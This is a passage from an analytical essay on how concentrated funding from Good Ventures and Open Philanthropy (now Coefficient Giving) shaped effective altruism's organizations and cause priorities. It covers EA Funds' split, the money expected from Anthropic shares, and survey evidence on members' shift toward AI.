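EA Funds and Open Philanthropy also overlapped in personnel. Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel, who supervised both of them there, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which housed EA Funds, and regularly advised the head of EA Funds on strategy.

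EA Funds announced in August 2023 that it would separate from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed this earlier that year, after FTX's Future Fund shut down. The two fund chairs were to step down, and a different board member would advise the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy's employees could still serve as ordinary fund managers. The two organizations hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that the people running them would feel freer to disagree with it. EA Funds also wanted to support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising.

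Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with an offer to give $2 for every $1 that others gave to either fund over six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. The offer excluded anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism or to reducing existential risk. Zabel thought matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on their existing major donors. The match was meant to give more weight to the judgment of donors outside Open Philanthropy, so she did not want people to read it as a strong endorsement.

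EA Funds published its forecasts with the announcement, and reported in December how much of the match each fund had used:

| | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed per month | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected donations per month | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Expected match per month | $240,000 | $133,000 |
| Expected shortfall per month | $640,000 | $600,000 |
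| Match used by 21 December 2023 | $3.5 million (all of it) | $1.3 million |

In four months, donors had given at least $1.75 million to the Long-Term Future Fund and about $650,000 to the Infrastructure Fund. Both amounts exceeded the six-month forecasts, but the Infrastructure Fund still expected not to use all of its matching money.

Under the 2:1 match, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched money. That is less than its 83.5% share of the Infrastructure Fund's money but much more than its 39% share of the Long-Term Future Fund's, so the offer may have made the Long-Term Future Fund more dependent on Open Philanthropy while it lasted. The main change was that the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution now depended on how much other donors gave.

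There is little sign that either fund changed its choice of causes. The match applied only if the funds kept operating broadly as before, which discouraged them from changing direction just as they were becoming independent. The head of EA Funds expected to decide some grants differently from Open Philanthropy but had no explicit plan to represent a wider range of views. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said that few of its grants relied on longtermist philosophy. Many did, however, assume a real chance of a large catastrophe from AI or biology within 20 to 100 years. The fund probably favored those subjects for its own reasons, although its managers had joined while Open Philanthropy staff chaired it.

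By late 2024, Open Philanthropy had moved away from supporting either fund, and the Infrastructure Fund said it was not very short of money. EA Funds merged with CEA in July 2025, so the funds are now part of one of the largest grantees of the program they had separated from.

### Who was responsible for the concentration?

Moskovitz had wanted more donors for years. He wrote in 2024 that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX was gone. Habryka replied that it had been a mistake to treat FTX and Open Philanthropy as enough plurality, and that he had said so at the time. Moskovitz said he had never thought two funders were enough, but had seen FTX as a sign that more would follow.

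Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helped Jaan Tallinn give money away, and on Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would attract donors besides Tallinn. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had repeatedly discouraged him from it.

A commenter found the complaint odd, since Tallinn was already willing to give large sums and it seemed natural for him to pay for the projects that helped him do so. The commenter argued that Open Philanthropy's money would only have turned an independent funder into another channel for its own grants. Habryka replied that he had asked for funding for software development and operating costs, not for money to give away. He conceded that leaving those costs to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision", but said the discouragement had mattered more. Most of it had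 come from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

That is weak evidence of a deliberate policy, but casual remarks from a main funder can have a large effect. Moskovitz was sorry that the staff might have dissuaded Habryka and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time and energy. He did not confirm that the staff had discouraged the projects.

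Moskovitz also argued that his power came from the lack of other donors, a view that resource dependence theory supports. But Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy had helped keep other donors scarce, and both could be right.

Others blamed the movement's career advice. Early effective altruists often recommended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. But in 2015, 80,000 Hours said it thought only a small proportion of people should do this in the long term. If more people had earned to give anyway, the movement would have had more donors.

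More earning to give would not have brought in much more money for movement building, though. According to one estimate from late 2024, the movement has about 10,000 people, a tenth of whom earn to give. If each of them gave $25,000 to $50,000, they would provide $25–50 million a year. Doubling their number would add another $25–50 million, equal to a quarter to a half of the movement-building money that Agarwalla traced in 2022, excluding FTX. But these donors give mostly to other causes. In a year of gifts through Giving What We Can's platform, only about $2 million of $34 million went to effective altruism or effective giving. At that rate, an extra $50 million would include about $3 million for movement building, less than CEA's funding gap for 2024.

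The person who made the estimate also pointed out that grantees can achieve only so much by fundraising from each other's donors. Suppose ten organizations spend $10 million each, and one funder supplies $90 million of the total. One organization can free itself by winning over all the other donors, but then the remaining nine depend entirely on the main funder. Average dependence on the main funder changes only if new money arrives or organizations spend less. Money from outside the movement counts as new, but one reader worried that it could pull organizations away from effective altruism, just as existing donors pull them toward their own interests.

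An endowment, which Moskovitz had once proposed, would have been another way to reduce dependence. The commenter who questioned Habryka's complaint thought that Open Philanthropy could create a truly independent grantmaker only by giving it money that could not be taken back. Such a grantmaker would not need its funding renewed, and it could keep operating if Moskovitz's opinions changed or his wealth fell.

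At a payout of 5% a year, an endowment would need $436 million to cover CEA's 2025 spending of $21.8 million. Moskovitz and Tuna also want to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and a permanent endowment would leave most of its money unspent. An endowment would also preserve the priorities of whoever chose its first trustees. If Open Philanthropy had picked them from its catastrophic-risks program in 2022, the endowed grantmaker would probably have favored AI too, with less reason to listen to anyone who disagreed.

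### Donors who use Coefficient Giving's advice

Open Philanthropy's main response was to recruit donors itself. Berger described several options for donors in 2024: joining a pooled fund, adding money to an existing program, or asking for advice on particular grants or help choosing a cause. The first pooled fund, which supports work against lead poisoning, raised $104 million to spend over four years, some of it from Good Ventures. The team that works with donors grew from two people to ten in 2025, and donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving.

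Coefficient Giving has not published a full breakdown by cause of the money from outside donors. Those donors gave more than $300 million in the two years before the organization changed its name, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and most of that went to global health. Work on catastrophic risks received tens of millions of dollars in the year to November 2024.

Good Ventures' AI budget has meanwhile grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and by September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. The forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicts that about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 will come from Good Ventures,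 with additional grants from dozens of other donors that Coefficient Giving advises.

If outside donors gave $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2026, as they did in 2025, and all of it went to AI, they would supply about 17% of its AI money. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true share is probably much lower unless outside giving has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving has become a multidonor organization mainly in health, while the AI work that many grantees have moved toward still depends on Good Ventures.

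Counting funders can also overstate the number of independent sources of money. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers in the field, warns that it may count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which the bulletin also lists separately.

Coefficient Giving is also enlarging its grantees' budgets to prepare them for a possible increase in donations from new donors. It has encouraged strong grantees to plan for higher salaries and more computing power. Its latest grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is worth $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four. This is a sensible way to prepare for growth, but if the new donations come late, the grantees will need even more money from Good Ventures than before.

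### Why some policy groups need a different funder

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that some policy groups can have more impact if most or all of their money comes from funders other than Good Ventures, regardless of the size of its budget. A group that advises a European government may do better with local funders, since officials could suspect an American foundation of trying to influence their laws. Other groups may want a funder without Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's connections to particular grantees or AI companies.

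Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that a policy group's donors affect whether politicians trust it, whereas a malaria charity can hand out the same bed nets whoever pays for them. Conservative groups therefore benefit from donors whom other conservatives recognize as fellow conservatives. Coefficient Giving usually advises AI policy donors separately because pooling their money would hide their identities. It also admits that it was slow to expand technical AI safety funding, and was glad that a smaller, independent fund had already begun.

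Many of Good Ventures' top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits its main funder to a share *c* of its budget, each dollar from others lets it accept *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars from the main funder. At a limit of 50%, each outside dollar allows one from Good Ventures. At 80%, CEA's figure for 2023, it allows four. Outside donors can have a lot of influence when grantees enforce a low limit, because the main funder cannot make up the difference if they give less.

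Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was recruiting donors when it made this estimate, but the claim is plausible because Good Ventures had declined to fund some good projects for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Habryka doubted that outside donors could replace Good Ventures, since those donors turn down most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Muehlhauser agreed that they decline most recommendations but said that the groups often got funded anyway. Both statements can be true. If Open Philanthropy recommends a group to five donors who decide independently, and each has a 25% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one will accept is about 76%. If the donors all react to the same political risk or consult the same friends, the chance could be much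 closer to 25%.

### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the charitable commitments that depend on those shares. The table values them all at the offering price of $83 a share:

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Commitment | When money could move |
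|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | The company has contributed the shares | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20 billion | About half of the staff take part | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for employees | about $46 billion | $1 or $3 for each $1 pledged, depending on length of service | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Seven cofounders' pledges | $112 billion | 80% of their equity, voluntary and revocable | Some in 2027, the rest by that November |

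These sums change with the share price. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the cofounders' pledges at $37.8 billion. By November the pledges had roughly tripled on paper, and they could fall just as far. The figures for employees come from an outside estimate. Employees may put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, so a charity could wait years for the money.

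Even a small part of this money could change the movement's funding. If employees gave 1% of their pledged shares to movement building, that would be about $200 million, not counting the match, which is more than the total Agarwalla found from all funders in 2022. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, about 6% of what Americans gave in 2025.

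The amount that will go to effective altruist causes is uncertain. Anthropic's staff have closer links to the movement than its competitors' staff do. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. However, she and her brother Dario, the chief executive, have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

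Anthropic's corporate gifts so far have mostly gone elsewhere. According to Canelakes, the company has pledged $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards.

Anthropic's employees may not favor AI safety as strongly as Good Ventures has in its recent grants. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities in global health and animal welfare preparing to ask the employees for support, and Peter Singer sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has already raised $2.3 million for farm animals through the charity platform FarmKind (Fortune, 2026). Donors claimed his first $250,000 of matching money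 in less than two days.

Patel also worked with Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal grants, to help organize dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming. The dinners may bring new money to a cause that gets little, but they also put Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures' longtime adviser, in a good position to influence where that money goes.

### Moskovitz's and Tuna's stake

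Moskovitz and Tuna also have a stake in Anthropic, which Moskovitz says they bought to promote safety. Longterm Wiki's page *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that they moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

If the vehicle can spend its money only on charity, the couple have given up any personal profit from those shares. Their grantees could still gain if Anthropic's value rises.

Critics suspect that the connection affects grants. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. According to Transformer, she accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejection alone is poor evidence of that, because Coefficient Giving declines most proposals and may have thought a pause campaign would not work. Muehlhauser has written that leading AI companies are creating enormous risks and that grantees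 criticize them too rarely. He also said that groups Open Philanthropy supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed.

### Would more donors make grantees freer?

Several donors who all favor AI would give a grantee some kinds of freedom but not others. Lightcone lost Good Ventures' support partly because Moskovitz did not want responsibility for the rationality community. A second large donor who cared about AI and did not mind the association with that community could have kept Lightcone funded. With several such donors, a group can offend one of them, hire a controversial researcher or criticize a grantmaker without risking its whole budget.

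CEA's position would hardly change if it had five donors interested only in AI instead of one, because five would be no more likely to pay for the events on animals and health that Robinson wanted. The new wealth will help fund such events only if some of its owners care about those causes or about the movement as a whole.

New donors may also rely on Coefficient Giving for advice. Most people who get rich at an AI company have little time to study charities, and Coefficient Giving offers them research and ready-made recommendations. It has publicly asked other funders to correct its blind spots, but Transformer points out that Anthropic's employees can do so only if they don't leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving. If twenty donors all followed its advice, grantees would depend on its judgment almost as much as before.

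A sudden increase in money can also make it harder to tell what applicants believe. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) recalls the months before FTX collapsed, when large grants seemed easy to get. jenn quotes a forum post from that period about people boasting online that they had only pretended to care about a cause to get a grant. Adding donors would not prevent this if they all rewarded the same professed beliefs.

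The conflict of interest is most serious for groups that evaluate AI companies. An evaluator that depends on gifts of Anthropic stock has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently, and perhaps to judge its competitors more harshly. Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's new safety policy, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. The policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

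Some groups already restrict gifts tied to AI companies. Transformer reports that METR, which tests what AI systems can do, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large AI companies. A stricter rule against gifts from anyone whose wealth depends on an AI company would protect an evaluator's reputation but leave it with few large donors, and it might rule out Good Ventures.

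## Surveys, dates and organizations with other funders

Most members of the effective altruism movement have no grant from Open Philanthropy to protect. If they moved toward AI at about the same time as the organizations did, a wish to please the funder cannot fully explain the shift. The funder still has some influence on members, since many of them read 80,000 Hours and attend CEA's conferences. But their opinions are the best available guide to what people in the movement would have concluded if they had not needed money to pay staff.

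### Members' ratings since 2015

The EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities now runs, asks how much effective altruists should prioritize each of about a dozen causes. Respondents rate each cause from 1 (it should receive no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). A 3 means it should receive significant resources, but less than the top priorities. The wording has barely changed since 2015, but the list of causes is different.

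| Survey | Respondents | How the causes stood |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Global poverty far ahead |
| 2019 | at least 1,944 | Global poverty first; 41% chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area |
| 2020 | | Global poverty first, then AI and research into priorities |
| 2022 | about 3,000 | Global poverty, AI and biosecurity roughly level |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | AI and global health level, then biosecurity and animal welfare |

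In *EA Survey*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss estimated how often a respondent in 2022 would rate one cause above another. The estimate was close to 50% for every pairing of poverty, AI and biosecurity. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that by 2024 about 70% of respondents considered AI at least a near-top priority, and about 70% thought the same of global health. AI was a top priority for 35%, global health for 30% and animal welfare for 21%.

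AI's rating rose gradually and matched global health's after about nine years. Animal welfare's rating rose steadily over the same period, which is hard to explain if members simply absorbed the priorities of the program that paid for their conferences and student groups. Open Philanthropy's separate grants for farm animals may have helped, but little of its movement-building money was for that purpose. The explanation also doesn't easily account for biosecurity, whose rating fell between 2022 and 2024 even though it was one of the program's two special interests.

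The movement's members also continued to support causes other than AI. In 2024 the average survey respondent wanted to give 35% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, 37% to people alive today and 24% to animals. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement that effects on the very distant future matter most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating as a cause rose. Some people who newly prioritize AI may therefore expect a disaster in their own lifetimes without being particularly committed to longtermism, although people who rate AI highly still tend to favor longtermist spending.

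### Engagement, persuasion and departure

Opinion differs most between people who are deeply involved in the movement and those who are not. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to causes such as poverty and mental health. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. The groups still differed in 2024, when highly engaged respondents wanted to give 39% of resources to longtermist causes and less engaged respondents wanted to give 30%.

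One explanation is that people change their minds as they learn more. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked respondents whether they prioritized a different cause from the one they had favored when they joined, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said yes. Most of these had moved away from global poverty, and a little over half now favored the long-term future. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched.

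The balance of opinion can also shift because people leave. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for having lost interest in the movement over the previous year. Suppose a group has 50 members who favor AI and 50 who favor global health. If 20 of the second group leave, the share favoring AI rises from 50% to 62.5% without anyone changing their mind. The survey recruits a new sample each time instead of following the same people, so its results cannot be used to distinguish people leaving from people changing their minds.

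The 2020 survey results fit people leaving, or choosing how involved to get, somewhat better than they fit slow persuasion. Respondents' priorities were more closely related to how engaged they were than to how many years they had spent in the movement, and the link with engagement held among people who had joined in the same year. If conferences and websites gradually converted people, time in the movement should have mattered more. People who care about AI may instead become more engaged because they find more jobs and events that suit them.

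Rethink Priorities also examined how cause preferences differed between groups in 2019. Other things being equal, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as their cause. Members of LessWrong, long a center of concern about AI, were 20 points more likely to do so. The coaching result is consistent with 80,000 Hours, a grantee, passing on its priorities, but people already worried about AI also had more reason to ask for coaching. The full model accounted for only about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

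Elsey and Moss suggested that concern about existential risks might also have risen up to 2022 because the movement's organizations were drawing more attention to those risks. That would be an indirect effect of funding. A student could come to favor AI as a cause because of a course that the catastrophic-risks program paid for, without knowing who paid. The student would then appear in the survey as someone with no financial reason to agree with the funder.

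The sample is also a problem, because nobody has a complete list of effective altruists to draw it from. *EA Survey 2019 Series* warns that its respondents are disproportionately people who subscribe to the movement's media. Changes in the results over time may partly reflect who answered. One reader of Ballan's summary also asked why there had been no survey in 2025, the year 80,000 Hours narrowed its work.

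Survey results can also depend on who is sampled. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that people active in more than ten cause areas generally considered AI and other existential risks less promising than global health and animal welfare. Low engagement probably doesn't explain this, since the authors said nearly all respondents were highly engaged. Respondents' guesses about what the community believed were closer to the EA Survey's 2020 results than their own views were. Members may therefore overestimate how many others put AI first, and an organization's leaders could make the same mistake when deciding what their audience wants.

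### Leaders' surveys and their guest lists

CEA regularly gathers people who run, fund or advise effective altruist organizations. It called the meeting the Leaders Forum in 2019 and later the Meta Coordination Forum. Before or during the meeting, guests answer a survey on how the movement should divide its resources over the next five years. The table compares their average answers with those of ordinary members, who answered a similar question in the winter of 2023–24:

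| Group | Respondents | AI | Global health | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2019 | 33 | similar to 2024 | 11% | 10% |
| Leaders, 2023 | 41 | 47% | 14% (all work for people alive today) | 12% (all animals) |
| Members, 2023–24 | about 600 | 23% | 30% | 19% |
| Leaders, 2024 | 25 | 27% | 16% | 15% |

In all three years, leaders wanted to give global health about half as much as members did, or less. They favored AI much more than members did in 2023, but not in the other two years. They wanted to put more into movement building, research into priorities and other long-term work instead.

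AI's share among leaders seems to have risen by about 20 points between 2019 and 2023, then fallen by as much within a year. Leaders' opinions are unlikely to have changed that much in a year when AI was improving quickly. The questions probably explain part of the drop, since the 2023 survey offered six broad purposes and the 2024 survey a longer list of causes, which tends to spread answers out. The guests had also changed. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* notes that CEA chose the 2024 guests with branding and funding decisions in mind. Agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas had dropped by over a point on a seven-point scale, and Rethink Priorities warned that this too might reflect the change in guests.

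The guest list also affected the 2019 results. Six of the 33 responses to CEA's survey of that year's guests came from Open Philanthropy, more than from any other organization. Two respondents came from animal groups, and none of the organizations the survey named was a global health charity. A critic pointed out that about half of the respondents lived in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. One of the people behind the survey conceded in *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* that the event "did skew longtermist". CEA had reasonably wanted people who influenced the movement as a whole rather than specialists, but the organizations with that influence were largely the ones that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team funded.

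An invented example shows how the echo chamber that Robinson worried about could form. Suppose leaders who specialize in AI would give it 60% of the movement's resources and other leaders would give it 20%. If half the guests at a meeting specialize in AI, the average answer is 40%. The organizers take this as a sign that AI is important and fill 70% of the next meeting with AI specialists, which raises the average to 48%. If specialists make up 90% of a later meeting, the average reaches 56%. It rises even though every guest answers honestly and nobody changes their mind. A funder can start this process without seeing the guest list, because organizations with large grants have more senior staff to invite.

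In 2023, CEA also asked guests in a separate anonymous survey how far their organization "ends up deferring" to Open Philanthropy in its priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to CEA. This is some of the best evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence, since the respondents were describing their own organizations and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

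The figure has weaknesses. Only 23 of the 45 people invited to take the anonymous survey did so, and the question combined trust in the funder's research with the need for its money. The guests also included at least five people from Open Philanthropy itself, who may have answered 7, for complete deference. Even if all five did, the other 18 would have averaged about 3.7, well above the score for CEA.

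### When the funder changed its mind

The movement and its funder influenced each other, and on AI the influence seems to have begun with the movement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky explained how he had gone from skeptic to advocate. In 2007, he first heard the argument that advanced AI might be dangerous. Parts of it intrigued him, but he wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried.

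He guessed that the experts had good reasons they had not bothered to explain. One possible reason was that people might build AI only as a tool that answers questions, much as mapping software suggests a route, and never as an agent that pursues its own goals. As he got to know AI researchers, he found no settled case against the worry. He also saw how people received *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, and heard reports of a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute had held in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions that nobody had a professional reason to study.

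He was surprised that such an important subject had received so little attention, and that much of that attention came from effective altruists. He had once thought of AI as a strange preoccupation of theirs, but now considered it a major case in which they had noticed something important early. His change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up the subject.

The essay also explains why Open Philanthropy began to fund the movement. Karnofsky had long given little weight to the views of effective altruists he had not met through their support of GiveWell's charities, because they seemed to him too ready to accept unusual conclusions from simple arguments. He came to respect them partly because of AI, and partly because farm animal welfare and biosecurity had held up well when his staff investigated them. He now saw effective altruists as the closest thing Open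 Philanthropy had to a peer group. In the same month, Open Philanthropy made its first sizable grant to a group that promoted effective altruism.

If the funder supported the movement partly because of its early concern about AI, some of their later agreement predates the funding. 80,000 Hours also ranked AI first in 2016, before it had received any of the funder's money. But the 2015 survey suggests that the people Karnofsky had come to respect were a minority of the movement, and his grants could have helped that minority grow. The movement may therefore have persuaded the funder about AI and also have become more focused on AI because of the funder's grants.

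The dates are compatible with influence in either direction after that:

| Period | Funder | Members | Public events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Gives about $30 million a year in all; begins AI safety grants | Poverty far ahead | *Superintelligence*; Puerto Rico conference |
| 2016–17 | Karnofsky's essay; total giving reaches $200–300 million | AI rising | |
| 2018–20 | Total giving held steady; movement-building team expands | AI rising | COVID-19 |
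| Late 2022 | Movement-building grants at a new high | AI level with poverty | FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024–25 | Separate call for AI capacity-building; technical AI safety grants more than triple | AI level with health, animals close behind | |

The totals up to 2020 come from 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, which covers every cause. They include some very large single grants, such as one to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy then kept its giving roughly constant for several years while it reviewed its progress and hired staff. Members' concern about AI kept rising during those years, so the rise did not depend on growth in the funder's total spending. The rise is harder to separate from the effect of movement-building grants, which grew quickly from 2019.

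ChatGPT came too late to explain most of the change in members' opinions. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, while the 2022 survey was under way, and AI had almost caught up with global poverty by then. The release could still have affected organizations more than members. Many people outside the movement became interested in AI for the first time, so a career advice organization that had ranked AI first for six years had a much larger audience for the subject. That would give it a reason to change its work even if its beliefs and funding stayed the same.

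AI has continued to improve very quickly through 2026, which strengthens the case that turning to it was wise but has no bearing on whether organizations decided independently. An organization that narrowed its work in 2025 only to please a funder would now look as farsighted as one that had studied the evidence for years. An organization that judged carefully and kept working on malaria would have been as independent as one that judged carefully and turned to AI.

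### Giving by cause and opinion by cause

If members' opinions followed the money, a cause should gain support when donors give it more and lose support when they give less. Jacco Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, combined the grant records of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with totals from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. He removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. A reader used his original figures to calculate how giving had changed from 2022 to 2024, a period that also falls between two EA Surveys:

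| Cause | Change in giving | Members' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | −9% | Did not rise |
| Longtermist causes, including AI | −13% | AI rose, biosecurity fell |
| Animal welfare | −23% | Rose |
| Movement building and research into priorities | −21% | Did not rise |

Animal welfare lost the largest share of its funding, yet support for it grew over the same short period. Opinion may take several years to respond to changes in funding.

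The AI comparison is less clear because the longtermist category also includes pandemics and other risks. When a reader asked for more detail, Rubens made a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants. Funding for AI had increased, while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as it had been over the previous five years. The reader could not reconcile this with the decline of several well-known groups working on those other risks, such as ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

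Rubens first concluded that effective altruist giving had been falling steadily since 2022 and that AI was taking funding from global health. He withdrew some of his conclusions after readers sent him more data. His revised totals added Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and grants that Open Philanthropy had not published, and they no longer suggested an overall decline. The additions covered only recent years, so the new totals are not comparable with the old ones.

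The figures for 2025 are especially rough. Rubens estimated part of the year's giving by doubling the total for the first six months, and one reader thought Open Philanthropy's public database might omit as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The totals also leave out donors who support the same charities without belonging to the movement. Foerster has since built a site that collects the major funders' figures automatically (*EA Grants Database*, 2026). It is easier to keep up to date but still relies on what the funders choose to publish.

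Even with these gaps, giving clearly does not match what members want. Animal advocacy receives about 7% of effective altruist giving, while members and leaders would give it roughly 18–24%. AI also gets less than its supporters would like. Global health gets more than double the share members would give it, largely because GiveWell attracts donors who have little to do with the movement and Good Ventures gives so much to GiveWell's recommended charities.

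AI accounts for a much larger share of the movement's jobs than of its money. About 630 respondents to the 2024 survey worked for effective altruist organizations or did similar work directly. Of these, 42% worked on AI, 31% on building the movement, 19% on global health and 18% on animal welfare, with some working on more than one. Malaria charities need money far more than recruits, so a movement can give most of its money to global health while newcomers mainly meet people who work on AI. The funder's overall balance between causes, which favors health, is therefore a poor guide to which cause its grants make most visible to members.

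### Organizations outside the catastrophic-risks program

The comparison with other funders is much thinner than the evidence on opinion. The natural candidates are organizations in the same movement that received little from the catastrophic-risks program:

- Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, still worked mainly on global health and animal welfare as of 2025.
- Giving What We Can has kept recommending ways to give to several causes.
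- Probably Good was still giving career advice on a wide range of causes when 80,000 Hours narrowed its work.
- Founders Pledge advises its members on global health, climate change and catastrophic risks, among other causes.

None of the four organizations had made AI its main subject by 2025. On its face, this supports the idea that funding mattered, because they saw the same progress in AI as 80,000 Hours did.

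These organizations also received money from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave Probably Good $250,000 in May 2024 through Effective Giving & Careers, and its health side also supported Ambitious Impact. Good Ventures gave Founders Pledge $2.25 million in general support in February 2023. The comparison is therefore partly between two programs of one donor. This rules out the idea that Good Ventures' money pushes every recipient toward AI. The effect seems to depend on which program an organization deals with.

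Each program also chose organizations that already suited it. Ambitious Impact was starting health and animal charities before it had a large funder, and would have had to abandon most of its expertise to work on AI. 80,000 Hours only had to give up its secondary subjects. Probably Good existed largely because some people wanted a broader adviser. Ambitious Impact and Probably Good might have stayed broad, and 80,000 Hours might have narrowed, whoever funded them.

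The comparison also covers just six organizations, including CEA and 80,000 Hours, and only 80,000 Hours turned from several causes to AI. Even if funding made no difference to which of the six turned to AI, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was one of the two that the catastrophic-risks program mainly funded. The six are also well-known organizations that have survived. A group that lost its funding because it would not work on AI, or that closed after trying to work on it, is much less likely to appear in such a list.

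AI groups with other main donors show that serious interest in AI did not require the movement's main funder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was worrying about advanced AI in the 2000s, long before Good Ventures existed. The Future of Life Institute, whose conference helped change Karnofsky's mind, made its first research grants in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money. Lightcone kept working on AI after Good Ventures left, and Forethought opened with money from two donors it did not name.

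But most of these groups were concerned with AI from the beginning, so they provide no evidence of what would have persuaded a general organization to change. Their donors were also interested in AI. Forethought comes closest to shifting to AI with money from other sources, but its founders were familiar with the funder's views.

A better comparison would be a conference organizer or career adviser about the size of CEA or 80,000 Hours whose main donor cared about every cause, but the movement has no such organization. If one existed and had turned to AI in 2025, funding would look like a much less important reason for the shift.
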